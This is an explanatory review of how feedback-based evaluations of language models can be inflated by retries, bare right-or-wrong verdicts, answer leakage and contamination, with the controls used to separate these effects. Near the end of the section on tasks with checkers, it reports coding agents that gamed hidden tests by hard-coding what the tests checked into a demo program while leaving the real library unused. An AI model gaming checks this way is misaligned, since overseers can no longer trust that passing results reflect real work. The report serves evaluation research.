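# Contamination and answer leakage when language models are tested with feedback

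## What a higher score after feedback is supposed to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with recorded answers that researchers use to measure what a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do. In the standard test, the model gets one try at each question. In a feedback evaluation, when the model gets a question wrong, a person or an automated system comments on the error and the model tries again. The score after several rounds is usually higher than the score on the first try, which could be a sign that the model can reason its way out of a mistake when it has help.

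Researchers test models with feedback because people now use them that way. A programmer, for example, asks for a change, looks at the result, complains, and gets a revision. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores without feedback don't show how well a model handles that exchange. Across 26 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the paper found almost no correlation (−0.08) between gains from extra independent tries and gains from tries with feedback. So using feedback is probably a separate ability that tests could measure. But a score can also rise after feedback for reasons that involve little or no reasoning.

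### One question, several attempts

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) describe their test procedure in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* The solver, which is the model under test (they call it the student), first sees only the problem, such as an olympiad problem from the Omni-MATH benchmark, and must end its attempt with one final answer. A program compares that answer with the reference answer, the one the benchmark counts as correct. If they match, the episode ends.

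If they disagree, the solver gets feedback. In this study the feedback comes from another language model, the "teacher", though a person or a program could provide it. The teacher reads the problem and the failed attempt, with instructions to find the most important mistake and give targeted help without revealing the final answer. The solver then receives the teacher's message, its own earlier attempt and a request to revise. The program checks the new answer, and the process repeats until the solver succeeds or reaches the limit, which Cupiał and colleagues set at ten attempts.

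Even an empty message would reveal to the solver that its last answer was wrong. Feedback that contains only this information is a verdict. A verdict is an oracle label if it comes from the reference answer and either steers the solver or stops the loop.

Studies differ in how much of the answer key the feedback giver receives. In the main mathematics runs of Cupiał and colleagues, it received none of the key; in side experiments, it received the final answer or the full solution. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it always received the final answer, plus the worked solution where the benchmark had one. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) builds its whole method on giving the feedback giver information that the solver lacks, either the reference solution or the results of hidden tests.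 The two can be the same model. A second look at a failed attempt may help a little by itself, but most of what the feedback giver can add in this design has to come from that extra information.

### The scores

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items and the solver gets 300 right on the first attempt. It then retries the other 200 with feedback, up to a limit of five attempts per item including the first, and gets 120 of them right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 84%.

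The usual measures, with the formulas that Cupiał and colleagues use, come out as follows:

- **acc@k** is the number of items the solver got right within k attempts, divided by the number of all items. So acc@1 = 300/500 = 60% and acc@5 = 420/500 = 84%.
- **Gain** = acc@k − acc@1, which is 24 percentage points.
- **Normalized gain** = (acc@k − acc@1) / (1 − acc@1), which is 0.24/0.40 = 0.6. This is the share of the initial failures that the solver recovered, 120 out of 200.
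- **Mean acc@k** = (acc@1 + acc@2 + … + acc@K) / K, where K is the attempt limit. It rewards early recovery. If the 120 items arrive as 60, 30, 20 and 10 on attempts two to five, acc@k runs 60, 72, 78, 82, 84 and the mean is 75.2%. If all 120 arrive on the second attempt, the mean is 79.2%, with the same final score.

Klissarov and colleagues call acc@k "cumulative accuracy". Yen and colleagues call it Seq@K and warn that it has no definite meaning until one says what kind of feedback the solver received.

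Normalized gain accounts for a strong solver having less room to improve. In data from Cupiał and colleagues, with Gemma 4 26B giving feedback on Omni-MATH, Llama 8B gained 40.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B gained 15.0. But Llama started at 11.0% and GPT-OSS at 54.7%, so their normalized gains are 0.46 and 0.33, a much narrower gap. This comparison still isn't quite fair, because the items GPT-OSS failed at first are presumably harder on average than the ones Llama failed.

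Acc@k can't fall as k increases. Only failed items go back to the solver, and a solved item stays marked as solved, so every item solved within two attempts also counts as solved within three. Jiang and colleagues state this about their own protocol, where accuracy is "monotonically non-decreasing" by construction.

This means that even nonsensical feedback can't lower the score, which at worst stays flat. If the solver's answers vary between tries, so that it has some chance of getting a failed item right, the score should rise whatever the messages contain. The 300 items solved at the start receive no feedback, so the test can't show whether the same feedback giver would have led the solver to abandon some correct answers. Gain has the same problems, because subtracting acc@1 removes the solver's starting level but not the effect of trying again.

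### From a score to a claim

Whether 84% supports a claim about reasoning is a question of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, defines this as the degree to which a score provides evidence for a claim about the phenomenon of interest. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. Using the metric as evidence about the phenomenon requires an argument, and only 53.4% of the benchmark articles reviewed offered evidence for theirs.

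Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow from psychological testing a way to structure the argument from a score to a conclusion. On this view, validity is a property of the inference, not of the test alone. A score implies a conclusion only when combined with certain assumptions. Their procedure is to state the intended inference, list the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then limit the claim to what the evidence supports.

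They apply this even to the most modest inference, from a benchmark score to performance on new items of the same kind. One of their conditions for that inference is that the evaluation data are independent of the model. A feedback loop can weaken this independence because the reference answer, which a one-try test uses only for scoring after the solver has finished, now influences the second attempt. It always does so through the verdict, and also through the wording of the message if the feedback giver has seen the key.

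### Leakage and contamination

Answer leakage happens during the test, when the feedback or some other input supplies the answer and the solver doesn't have to work it out. Jiang and colleagues used a filter to guard against the crudest kind. If a feedback message contained the sentence "The final answer is 42" and 42 was correct, the filter replaced the number with a placeholder so that the solver couldn't score a point by copying it. That message is an explicit leak. An implicit leak lets the solver infer the answer with little or no work, without stating it.

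Contamination occurs when the solver is exposed to a test item or its answer before the test, usually in training. The clearest examples come from tests that show a model only part of each question. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, the first 40% of each question in the MATH-500 benchmark. The model reproduced the missing text exactly for 39.2% of the questions. With 80% of the text, it gave the correct final answer to 63.8% of them. Such tests can also flag problems that a model has not seen. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) found that an exact-match test with 80% of the text flagged 6.2% of the problems in a 2026 mathematics competition, although those problems were newer than every model tested. Still, guessing is a poor explanation for a 39.2% rate when the model saw less than half of each question.

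The literature doesn't distinguish contamination from leakage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied systems that search the web while they answer. In one case, a system found the answer to a medical question on Chegg, a homework-help site, and adopted it in place of its own reasoning. They call this contamination, but the answer arrived during the test, so it is leakage in the sense above. The distinction matters in practice because an evaluator can check every feedback message for leaks but can't inspect the training data of most models.

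### Four premises

The inference from score to ability can now be set out in full. The score rose after feedback, so the model reasons better with feedback, provided that:

1. the rise exceeds what extra attempts and bare verdicts would have given;
2. the feedback did not supply the answer;
3. the model did not already have the answer;
4. the improvement reaches items without feedback, if the claim is about lasting improvement.

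In the invented example, the first three premises concern the 120 recovered items. The solver might have got some of them right on any second try. On others, the message may have given the answer away or led the solver to recall something from its training. The claim is only about the remaining items, where the solver used a comment to find and fix its mistake. The score is 84% regardless of how many items fall into each group.

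Extra attempts alone can raise scores a lot. When Cupiał and colleagues asked solvers to revise without giving them any feedback, accuracy on Omni-MATH rose by 20.7 points on average. They conclude that improvement over several turns is often not evidence that solvers used feedback.

For premise 2, Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, showed experimentally how strongly a score can follow a supplied answer. Their solvers looked up answers rather than working in a feedback loop, but the same reasoning applies. For each question, they planted a source that stated the correct answer and, in a matched run, the same source with a wrong answer of the same type. Scores were 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct answer, though this difference overstates how much it helped if the wrong answers misled the solvers. In research on teaching, *Investigating Learner-Aware Design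 of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) excluded messages that gave away the answer, because they would have confused the effect of a feedback style with the effect of disclosure. Without them, two of the five differences it lists between styles were no longer statistically significant, although the smaller sample may account for part of that.

Premise 3 is odd because a solver that already had the answer would be expected to give it on the first attempt. The solver may have only a partial memory of the answer, which a hint might then complete. Bean and colleagues point out that memorized fragments of an answer, or closely related material, can undermine a result just as a memorized item can. But contamination can also lower the gain, because an item the solver remembers perfectly is solved on the first attempt and never enters the feedback loop. Contamination therefore makes both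 60% and 84% hard to interpret, and it isn't obvious whether it raises or lowers the difference between them.

The premises must all hold for the same test. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, quotes the validity theorist Michael Kane's remark that a chain of reasoning "is only as strong as its weakest link", and adds the prior question of whether the links form a chain at all. A comparison with plain retries on one benchmark and a search for leaks on another may both be sound, but they can't be combined to support a claim about either benchmark unless someone shows that the result carries over. The same applies if the solver or feedback giver changes.

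Whether premise 4 is needed depends on the claim being made. An ordinary feedback evaluation doesn't change the solver itself, because the messages last only as long as the conversation. If the solver gets the same 500 questions in fresh conversations, its expected score is again 60%. This doesn't undermine the claim that the solver reasons better *with* feedback, which requires only the first three premises.

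Premise 4 also doesn't matter to a buyer choosing a tool that will be used with feedback. Yen and colleagues simulated that choice by picking a model on ten programming tasks and then running it on others, with details of its failed tests as feedback. Models picked by their results with feedback over three attempts went on to solve 96.8% of the other tasks, compared with 70.8% for models picked by five independent tries. Even premise 2 can be relaxed for this purpose. Yen and colleagues acknowledge that details of failed tests show the solver part of what the grader checks, and that the score measures success with that information. If the buyer's programmers will have the same kind of test results, the score is a good enough measure of how the tool will perform for them, though a weaker measure of reasoning. Premise 3 is still needed, because the buyer's own tasks won't have been in anyone's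 training data.

Claims that a model has *become* better, such as "it learned from its mistakes" or "it can now correct itself", do need premise 4. Klissarov and colleagues make claims of this kind. They trained models on feedback conversations about mathematics, and report that the skill carries over to programming and puzzles and that a model trained this way can correct itself with no teacher present. Some of their transfer tests still included a feedback giver. Those tests can show whether the model uses feedback better in a new subject, but not whether it does better without feedback. Klissarov and colleagues also ran tasks with no teacher, including maze navigation and Wordle, and only tests of that sort can support premise 4.

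## Feedback that says only right or wrong

Marking answers only as right or wrong can raise a model's score, sometimes by a lot, even if the model never finds its mistake. The feedback keeps the model from changing correct answers and rules out wrong ones.

### Protecting correct answers

In 2023, several papers reported that language models could correct their own reasoning when a prompt asked them to look it over. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that some of these results depended on the reference answer. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time, answer a question, write a critique of the answer, and answer again with the critique in view, for up to two rounds. With oracle labels, the loop ended as soon as the answer was correct. Without them, the solver had to decide for itself whether to keep what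 it had. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Solver and benchmark | First answer | With oracle labels | Without labels, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

CommonSenseQA consists of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. When GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers without oracle labels, its score fell by 34 points, which means that it abandoned at least 45% of the answers it had got right. Oracle labels made such a loss impossible. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so a request to review the answer pushed the model toward one of them.

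Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the arithmetic. Call the share of wrong first answers that a revision fixes the recovery rate, and the share of right first answers that it spoils the harm rate. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − first accuracy) × recovery rate − first accuracy × harm rate.

If the loop stops whenever an answer is correct, the harm rate is zero and only the first term remains. In one of Zhang's runs, Llama-3.1-70B revised its answers to 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions from the BoolQ benchmark. It corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 correct ones to wrong, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. If an oracle label had blocked those 159 changes, the same revisions would have raised the same model's accuracy by 3.7 points.

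The harm term matters more for strong solvers because they have more correct answers to lose. A solver that starts at 95% accuracy and fixes two-fifths of its errors gains two percentage points, but spoiling just over 2% of its correct answers cancels that gain.

### Self-correction without labels in newer models

The 2023 results are a poor guide to what current models can do. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, to revisit their answers without outside feedback. The models improved most clearly on SAT problems, which require finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Revision removed 66% of the initial errors on average. A model can check for itself whether its answer to a SAT problem is right by substituting the values into the formula. On multiple-choice questions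 from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level benchmark, all five models improved, but only two by a statistically significant amount.

Other results are less favorable. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models and found that a second pass lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.1% on four-option mathematics questions.

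Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and they often seem to check themselves along the way. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight of them on five mathematics benchmarks and found that the text after the first candidate answer mostly confirmed it and rarely corrected it. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering fixed only five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting.

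By contrast, *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that every model tested could recover from some of them. A planted error may be easier for a model to detect than one it made itself. Together, these results suggest that the harm rate varies a lot with the task.

*A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that training also matters. Models trained with only "try again" as feedback after each failure solved more problems, both on the first attempt and within five attempts, than models with ordinary single-attempt training.

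### Guessing among the remaining options

The first version of the paper by Huang and colleagues also included a baseline for the other effect of a verdict, ruling out wrong answers. Suppose the solver does no reasoning after a failure. It crosses out the rejected option and picks one of the others at random. A question with m options has m − 1 left after the first failure, and exactly one of them is right, so j different guesses include it with probability j/(m − 1). If the first accuracy is x, the accuracy after j retries is

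x + (1 − x) · j/(m − 1).

(The formula printed in the paper is off by one as indexed. Dividing the failures by 4 on the first retry, and what remains by 3 on the second, reproduces the paper's table.)

GPT-3.5 answered 75.8% of the five-option CommonSenseQA questions correctly on its first try. Guessing at random among the options not yet rejected would have raised this to 81.9% after one retry, 87.9% after two and 100% after four. With up to two retries, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, which is 1.8 points better than random guessing, or about 22 of the 1,221 questions. That difference is probably more than luck, but it is a small part of the 13.9-point gain. GPT-4 rose from 82.0% to 85.5%, less than the 91.0% that random guessing would have given.

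GPT-3.5 may have reasoned its way to many of the recovered answers, and the baseline doesn't rule that out. But a solver that did no reasoning would have scored almost as high, so we can't tell from the score whether GPT-3.5 was reasoning or guessing.

Tao and colleagues told five solvers whether each first answer was right or wrong, without revealing the correct option, and measured separately how often the solvers kept correct answers and how often they fixed wrong ones. The solvers kept 97% to 99.9% of their correct answers. With four options, a solver that rules out its first choice and guesses among the rest should fix 33.3% of its wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%, while Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B fixed only about 17%. For the weaker solvers, much of the benefit of the verdict over unaided revision came from keeping correct answers.

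A recovery rate of 17% means that the solver often repeated a rejected answer or moved to another wrong one. Solvers seldom work through the options systematically. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) saw similar inertia on multiple-choice questions when the model wasn't told whether its answer was right. A wrong first choice rarely changed to the right one over several rounds of review.

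Some evaluators limit the number of rounds to reduce guessing. Zhao, Pei and colleagues (2025), who tested models that read images as well as text, allowed only one round of automated feedback because further rounds tended to produce guesses. Even after one round, a bare verdict had a large effect. With GPT-4o giving feedback on a set of visual mathematics problems, Qwen2-VL-7B corrected 72.2% of its errors after a bare verdict and 66.8% after a verdict with an explanation. Most other solvers did better with GPT-4o's explanation, but a study that reported only the 66.8% would have wrongly credited the explanation for Qwen2-VL-7B's corrections.

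### The information in a verdict

How much guessing can achieve depends on the number of possible answers, and can be measured in bits. One bit of information halves a set of equally likely possibilities. If the solver gave its answer a probability p of being right, learning that it was wrong gives it log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits.

On a question with four equally likely options, the first "wrong" gives the solver log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. Identifying the answer takes 2 bits, and three rejections provide all of them (0.415 + 0.585 + 1). On the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the first "wrong" gives log₂(1000/999), or about 0.0014 bits. Identifying the answer takes almost 10 bits, and ten rejections provide less than 0.015.

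On a yes-or-no question, the verdict "wrong" gives the solver one bit of information, which is the entire answer. The verdict is therefore an implicit leak, even if the evaluator keeps the answer out of the message. A gain on BoolQ with verdicts would show only that the solver can say "no" after learning that "yes" was wrong.

Equal odds are a simplification. A solver that gave its answer a 90% probability gets 3.3 bits from "wrong", even on the AIME, because it had given that verdict only a 10% probability. But the AIME has a thousand possible answers, so the verdict barely helps the solver find a replacement unless it already had another candidate.

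Right-or-wrong feedback also makes it harder to compare retries after feedback with independent attempts. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns against equating accuracy after K turns with pass@K, the share of problems that at least one of K independent attempts solves. The two require similar amounts of computing, but a model that is told "wrong" between attempts has less uncertainty about the answer.

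### Ten retries with an oracle

If the number of possible answers matters this much, oracle labels should help more on multiple-choice tests than on tests with open answers. Results in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) allow a rough check. In the paper's method, Thought-ICS, the solver writes its reasoning one step at a time. When the oracle rejects the final answer, the solver marks one step as the first error. The program deletes that step and everything after it, and the solver continues from there. This can happen up to ten times per problem.

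They ran eight models on six benchmarks. Averages over the eight models, in percent, are:

| Benchmark | Answer format | First answer | With oracle and retries | Share of failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA | multiple choice | 70.9 | 89.6 | 64 |
| CommonSenseQA | multiple choice | 79.3 | 91.5 | 59 |
| GPQA | multiple choice | 36.3 | 68.5 | 51 |
| AMC23 | open | 49.1 | 71.6 | 44 |
| MATH-500, hardest level | open | 48.0 | 69.1 | 41 |
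| AIME | open | 23.5 | 40.9 | 23 |

The solvers recovered more than half of their failures on every multiple-choice benchmark and less than half on every open-ended one. The most telling result is on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The smallest model, with three billion parameters, started at 17%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing, and finished at 51%. It seems unlikely that a model this weak in graduate science reasoned its way to correct answers on another third of the questions after being told that its first attempts were wrong.

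The solver couldn't have eliminated options deliberately either, because its prompt doesn't include the rejected answer when it continues from the shortened reasoning. It produces one answer after another, and the loop stops if the oracle finds a correct one. Ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time when there are four options, but 1% of the time when there are a thousand. A majority vote over ten samples, which uses no oracle, raised the GPQA average only to 39.4%.

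This makes the AIME result better evidence of problem-solving than the GPQA result, although the gain is about half as large in points. Hardly any of the recovered AIME answers can be lucky guesses. Some may still come from a fresh attempt that would have succeeded without any verdict or search for the faulty step. Only a comparison with equal numbers of attempts can show this. Difficulty also complicates the comparison between formats, because AIME problems are harder for these models than most of the others. However, the solvers started lower on GPQA than on the hardest MATH problems and still recovered a larger share, which is the opposite of what difficulty alone would predict.

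### Tasks that come with a checker

Huang and colleagues argued that results with oracle labels have little practical meaning, because someone who already has the answer has little reason to ask a model for it. This argument is persuasive for arithmetic and trivia, but some tasks can be checked without knowing the answer. A proof assistant such as Lean can confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules, even if nobody has proved the theorem before. Unit tests are small programs that check whether code behaves as required, and Huang and colleagues accept that they make an oracle feasible for code.

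In such cases the verdict is part of the task. A mathematician who works with a proof assistant also sees rejected proofs and tries again, so a score that includes retries reflects how the work is actually done. The verdict also reveals very little about the answer, because the number of possible proofs or programs is enormous.

Right-or-wrong feedback suits formal proof better than code. A proof checker determines whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but tests cover only some of a program's behavior. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls additional tests "one-sided evidence" because they can expose a faulty program but can't certify a correct one. It cites an examination of one coding system's apparent successes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, which found that 31% had passed only because the tests were weak. A solver that retries until such tests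 pass has more chances to get a faulty program through.

### Realistic and fair tests

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and drew two distinctions that help to sort these cases. The first is between realistic and unrealistic tests. A test is realistic if a working application could have the information used for correction, and unrealistic if it couldn't, as with the reference answer to an ordinary question. Kamoi and colleagues hold that unrealistic tests can't answer any of the research questions they consider.

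The other distinction is between fair and unfair tests. A test is fair if the solver's first answer was the best it could give with the information available for correction. If the solver could search the web only when revising, the test is unfair, because a search might have improved the first answer too. An unfair test can still show that the final answer is better than those from other methods, but not that correction improves on the best first answer.

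Weak instructions can make a test unfair even without extra tools. Huang and colleagues reran an earlier experiment in which a model had to write text that included a given set of concepts. The feedback prompt in that experiment explained the task better than the initial prompt did, and self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the initial prompt, the first answer scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

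The same concern applies to a result from Samanta and colleagues, in which GPT-OSS-120B rose from 28% to 83% on the AIME using a version of their method with no oracle. This setup is realistic because the model checked its own work, but the model wrote its solutions without its usual preliminary reasoning. First answers in the related oracle runs averaged about 530 tokens (word fragments), while checking in the oracle-free runs took about 10,000 per problem. The first answer was probably far below the model's best, so much of the gain may come from later letting it think at length.

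Coding agents, which are models that edit and run code on their own, are a harder case when they are allowed to run a project's public tests but not the hidden tests that determine their score. Access to the public tests is realistic because a programmer on the project would have them. The hidden tests stand in for the reference answer, so showing the agent their results is unrealistic unless it will have something equivalent once deployed, such as a company server that runs private tests on every change.

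*Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) tests agents under four levels of feedback. At the lowest level, the agent submits once and can't use the public checking tools. In the main condition, it can build, run and test its code freely but gets no feedback from the hidden tests. The other two conditions add feedback from the hidden tests, up to detailed results. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) never shows the agent the hidden verdict, on the grounds that an agent working unattended wouldn't get one.

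Whether the test is fair depends on which submission counts as the first answer. Kamoi and colleagues classed correction with a code interpreter as fair because they thought a model couldn't easily use an interpreter to improve its initial response. That was reasonable in 2024, but a current agent can run code many times before it submits anything. If a study compares a first submission made without the public tests with a later one made with them, the difference measures the effect of having the tests. A fair comparison gives the agent those tests from the start.

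In *BackendForge* (2026), an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro could ask whether its program passed the hidden final tests. It was told only whether the program passed and, if not, at which stage it failed. The agent completed 7 of 56 tasks with this feedback, compared with 2 without it. Most tasks still failed, as one would expect when there is no short list of options to try.

In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents were assigned to build a software library. When they received feedback from the hidden tests, they wrote what the tests checked for directly into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. The tests passed, so a benchmark would have recorded these runs as successful corrections.

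## Telling the effect of feedback from the effect of more attempts

In the running example, a solver fails 200 of 500 questions on its first attempt and recovers 120 of them with feedback. To find out how many of the 120 it owes to the feedback, the evaluator needs a second run, the retry control. The same solver gets the same questions, the same number of attempts and the same stopping rule, but no informative feedback. The quantity of interest is then

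effect of feedback = gain with feedback − gain in the retry control.

Suppose the solver recovers 70 of its 200 failures in the control. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 74%, a gain of 14 points. The gain with feedback is 24 points, so feedback accounts for the other 10 points, or 50 items.

The 50 is a net figure. For example, the solver may have recovered 60 items in both runs, 60 more only with feedback, and 10 only without it. It may have recovered those 10 by luck, or the feedback may have misled it on them. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such pairs of runs, uses only the items that came out differently, here 60 against 10. The comparison is cleanest if both runs continue from the same first attempts, because otherwise they start with different failures.

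The effect of feedback also depends on the attempt limit. In *DecompGym* (2026), recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5 designed algorithms for large optimization problems. Of 972 pairings of a model with a problem, 119 failed at first. One retry with a judge's comments solved 94 of these, and one plain retry solved 67. After ten attempts, 970 pairings were solved with comments and 963 without. The comments therefore added 27 solved pairings at two attempts and 7 at ten, by which point nearly all were solved either way.

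### Four kinds of control

Evaluators use several kinds of retry control, which differ in what the solver sees before it tries again:

| Control | What the solver sees | What subtracting the control removes |
|---|---|---|
| Generic request to revise | the question, its failed attempt and "revise your solution" | extra attempts and a second look at its own work |
| Self-feedback | the same, plus a critique that it wrote itself | also the effect of having a critique at all |
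| Independent resampling | only the original question | extra attempts |
| Placebo feedback | its failed attempt and a message with irrelevant content | extra attempts, the second look, and the length and form of a message |

Independent resampling controls for the least, but it can be the hardest control to beat, because a failed attempt in the prompt may do harm. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested this with small code models on short Python tasks. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6% of the tasks at first and 68.8% after up to eight retries with its failed program and the test results in view. It also reached 68.8% when it saw its failed program and only a notice that it was incorrect, and it reached 74.9% when it started over each time. Retrying with the test results therefore scored 12.2 points higher than the first attempt, the same as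 retrying with the notice, and 6.1 points lower than starting over.

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. Across the three Qwen models, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the failed program when the model could see it, compared with 2% to 14% when it couldn't. The penalty was smaller for models with better first attempts, and at seven billion parameters the conditions did not differ significantly. Much stronger models did better with comments in *DecompGym*, at least on the first retry, so I don't expect resampling to work better in general.

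 The safest course is to run both controls.

A placebo helps separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message at all. Real feedback on another problem can serve as a placebo, but irrelevant advice can mislead the solver. Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, found this in training. They taught a model to correct flawed answers with the help of critiques, and varied only the critiques. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the model scored 31.7% after training with relevant critiques, 26.7% with a fixed generic sentence, and 18.3% with critiques from unrelated problems. Relevant critiques therefore appear to add 13.4 points when compared with mismatched ones, but only 5.0 when compared with the generic sentence. If mismatched feedback does similar harm during a test, using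 it as a placebo will make real feedback look better than it is.

A placebo can also resemble the real feedback too closely. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied why small models repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Its placebo showed a different call failing, but the two calls shared most of their wording, so the placebo could still prompt some of the copying it was meant to rule out.

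The better placebos keep the form of the real feedback and change only its content. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), models write software tests, and the real feedback lists the faults that earlier tests caught. The placebo uses the same template and the same amount of history but assigns the faults to tests at random.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, built a similar placebo for program repair. The experiment used 290 pairings of a small code model with a task on which eight earlier programs had all failed. Each condition allowed four new programs, and the models solved:

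- 8 pairings when they saw only their failed code;
- 11 when they saw the code and generic bullet points;
- 26 when they saw the code and the same number of bullet points with real test failures;
- 26 when they started afresh.

The real test failures beat the placebo by 15 pairings, so their content seems to have mattered. But they did no better than a fresh start, and İşcan concludes that they mainly repaired the harm done by the failed code. Even the advantage over the placebo is uncertain, because it reversed in a separate sample of 60 pairings.

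The right control therefore depends on the claim. A placebo tests whether the content of the feedback matters, and resampling tests whether feedback is a better use of the attempts than starting over. Equal attempts don't mean equal computation, though, because generating the feedback can take computation too. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) gave small models the same number of generated tokens under each method. No method significantly beat repeated sampling, and six methods that had the model judge or rewrite its own output did significantly worse.

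### Thirteen models as solvers and feedback givers

The largest of these comparisons is the main experiment of Cupiał and colleagues. They paired each of thirteen open-weight models, ranging from one billion to 120 billion parameters, as solver with all thirteen as feedback givers. The solvers had ten attempts at each item in four task sets: olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH), competitive programming (Codeforces), language puzzles (Linguini) and puzzles about transforming colored grids (ARC-AGI1). In the retry control, the solver saw its last attempt and was asked to revise it and "produce a corrected solution".

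The average gains after ten attempts, in percentage points, were:

| Task set | Plain retries | Self-feedback | Average feedback giver | Best feedback giver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 27.2 | 35.1 |
| Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 10.7 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI1 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 17.8 | 23.1 |

With the best feedback giver for each solver, feedback raised scores by 10.0 to 17.3 points more than plain retries did. With an average giver, the additional gain was 3.1 to 9.4 points, and plain retries produced about two-thirds or more of the total gain. Without a plain-retry control, the whole gain would have looked like an effect of feedback.

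The control also changes the earlier comparison between Llama 8B and GPT-OSS-120B. With feedback from Gemma 4 26B, Llama gained 40.8 points on Omni-MATH and GPT-OSS gained 15.0. With plain retries, they gained 15.2 and 14.3, so feedback added about 26 points for Llama and less than one point for GPT-OSS.

On Omni-MATH, six of the thirteen solvers gained less from their own critiques than from plain retries, but Qwen3.5-9B gained 53.1 points with self-feedback and 24.6 with plain retries. The average advantage of self-feedback was largest on Codeforces and ARC-AGI1, where the feedback giver also saw output from the checker, such as details of a failed test or a mismatched grid. The plain-retry prompt didn't include this information, so some of the advantage on these two benchmarks may come from the checker's output rather than the critique.

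Cupiał and colleagues also report that the choice of solver explains 80% to 96% of the variation in gain, while the choice of giver explains 1% to 13%. They take this as evidence that the ability to use feedback is the main bottleneck. But the gains in that analysis include what the solver would have gained just by retrying, which ranged from 7 to 50 points on Omni-MATH. Some of the variation between solvers must therefore reflect how much they benefit from any second attempt.

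The figures have three further problems. One is that the "best" giver is the one with the highest final score on the same items, so its score includes some luck. This luck can't explain the whole advantage. Even if all thirteen givers were equally good and every item were a coin flip, choosing the highest of thirteen scores on 512 items would add only about 3.7 points. Gemma 4 26B was also the best giver for ten of the thirteen solvers on Omni-MATH, which would be unlikely if the ranking were mostly noise. The column for the average giver avoids the problem because it involves no selection.

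A smaller problem is that the paper's text and main table disagree slightly. For example, in the text, plain retries are narrowly ahead of self-feedback in final accuracy on Linguini, but in the table they are behind, at 12.0% against 12.6%. The figures above come from the table, which matches the results for individual solvers.

The most serious problem concerns Gemma 4 31B on ARC-AGI1. Subtracting its gains from its final scores gives a first-attempt accuracy of 10.5% in the retry control, 53.3% with self-feedback and 53.7% with the best giver. The model has received no feedback at that point, so the three figures should be nearly equal. A gap of 43 points can't be chance, so something else must have differed between the runs, perhaps the output settings or the way the program read the answers. Using the same first attempts in all three conditions would have prevented the problem. Leaving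 this model out hardly changes the average gains, but it cuts the best giver's advantage over plain retries in final accuracy on ARC-AGI1 from 15.0 points to about 11.8.

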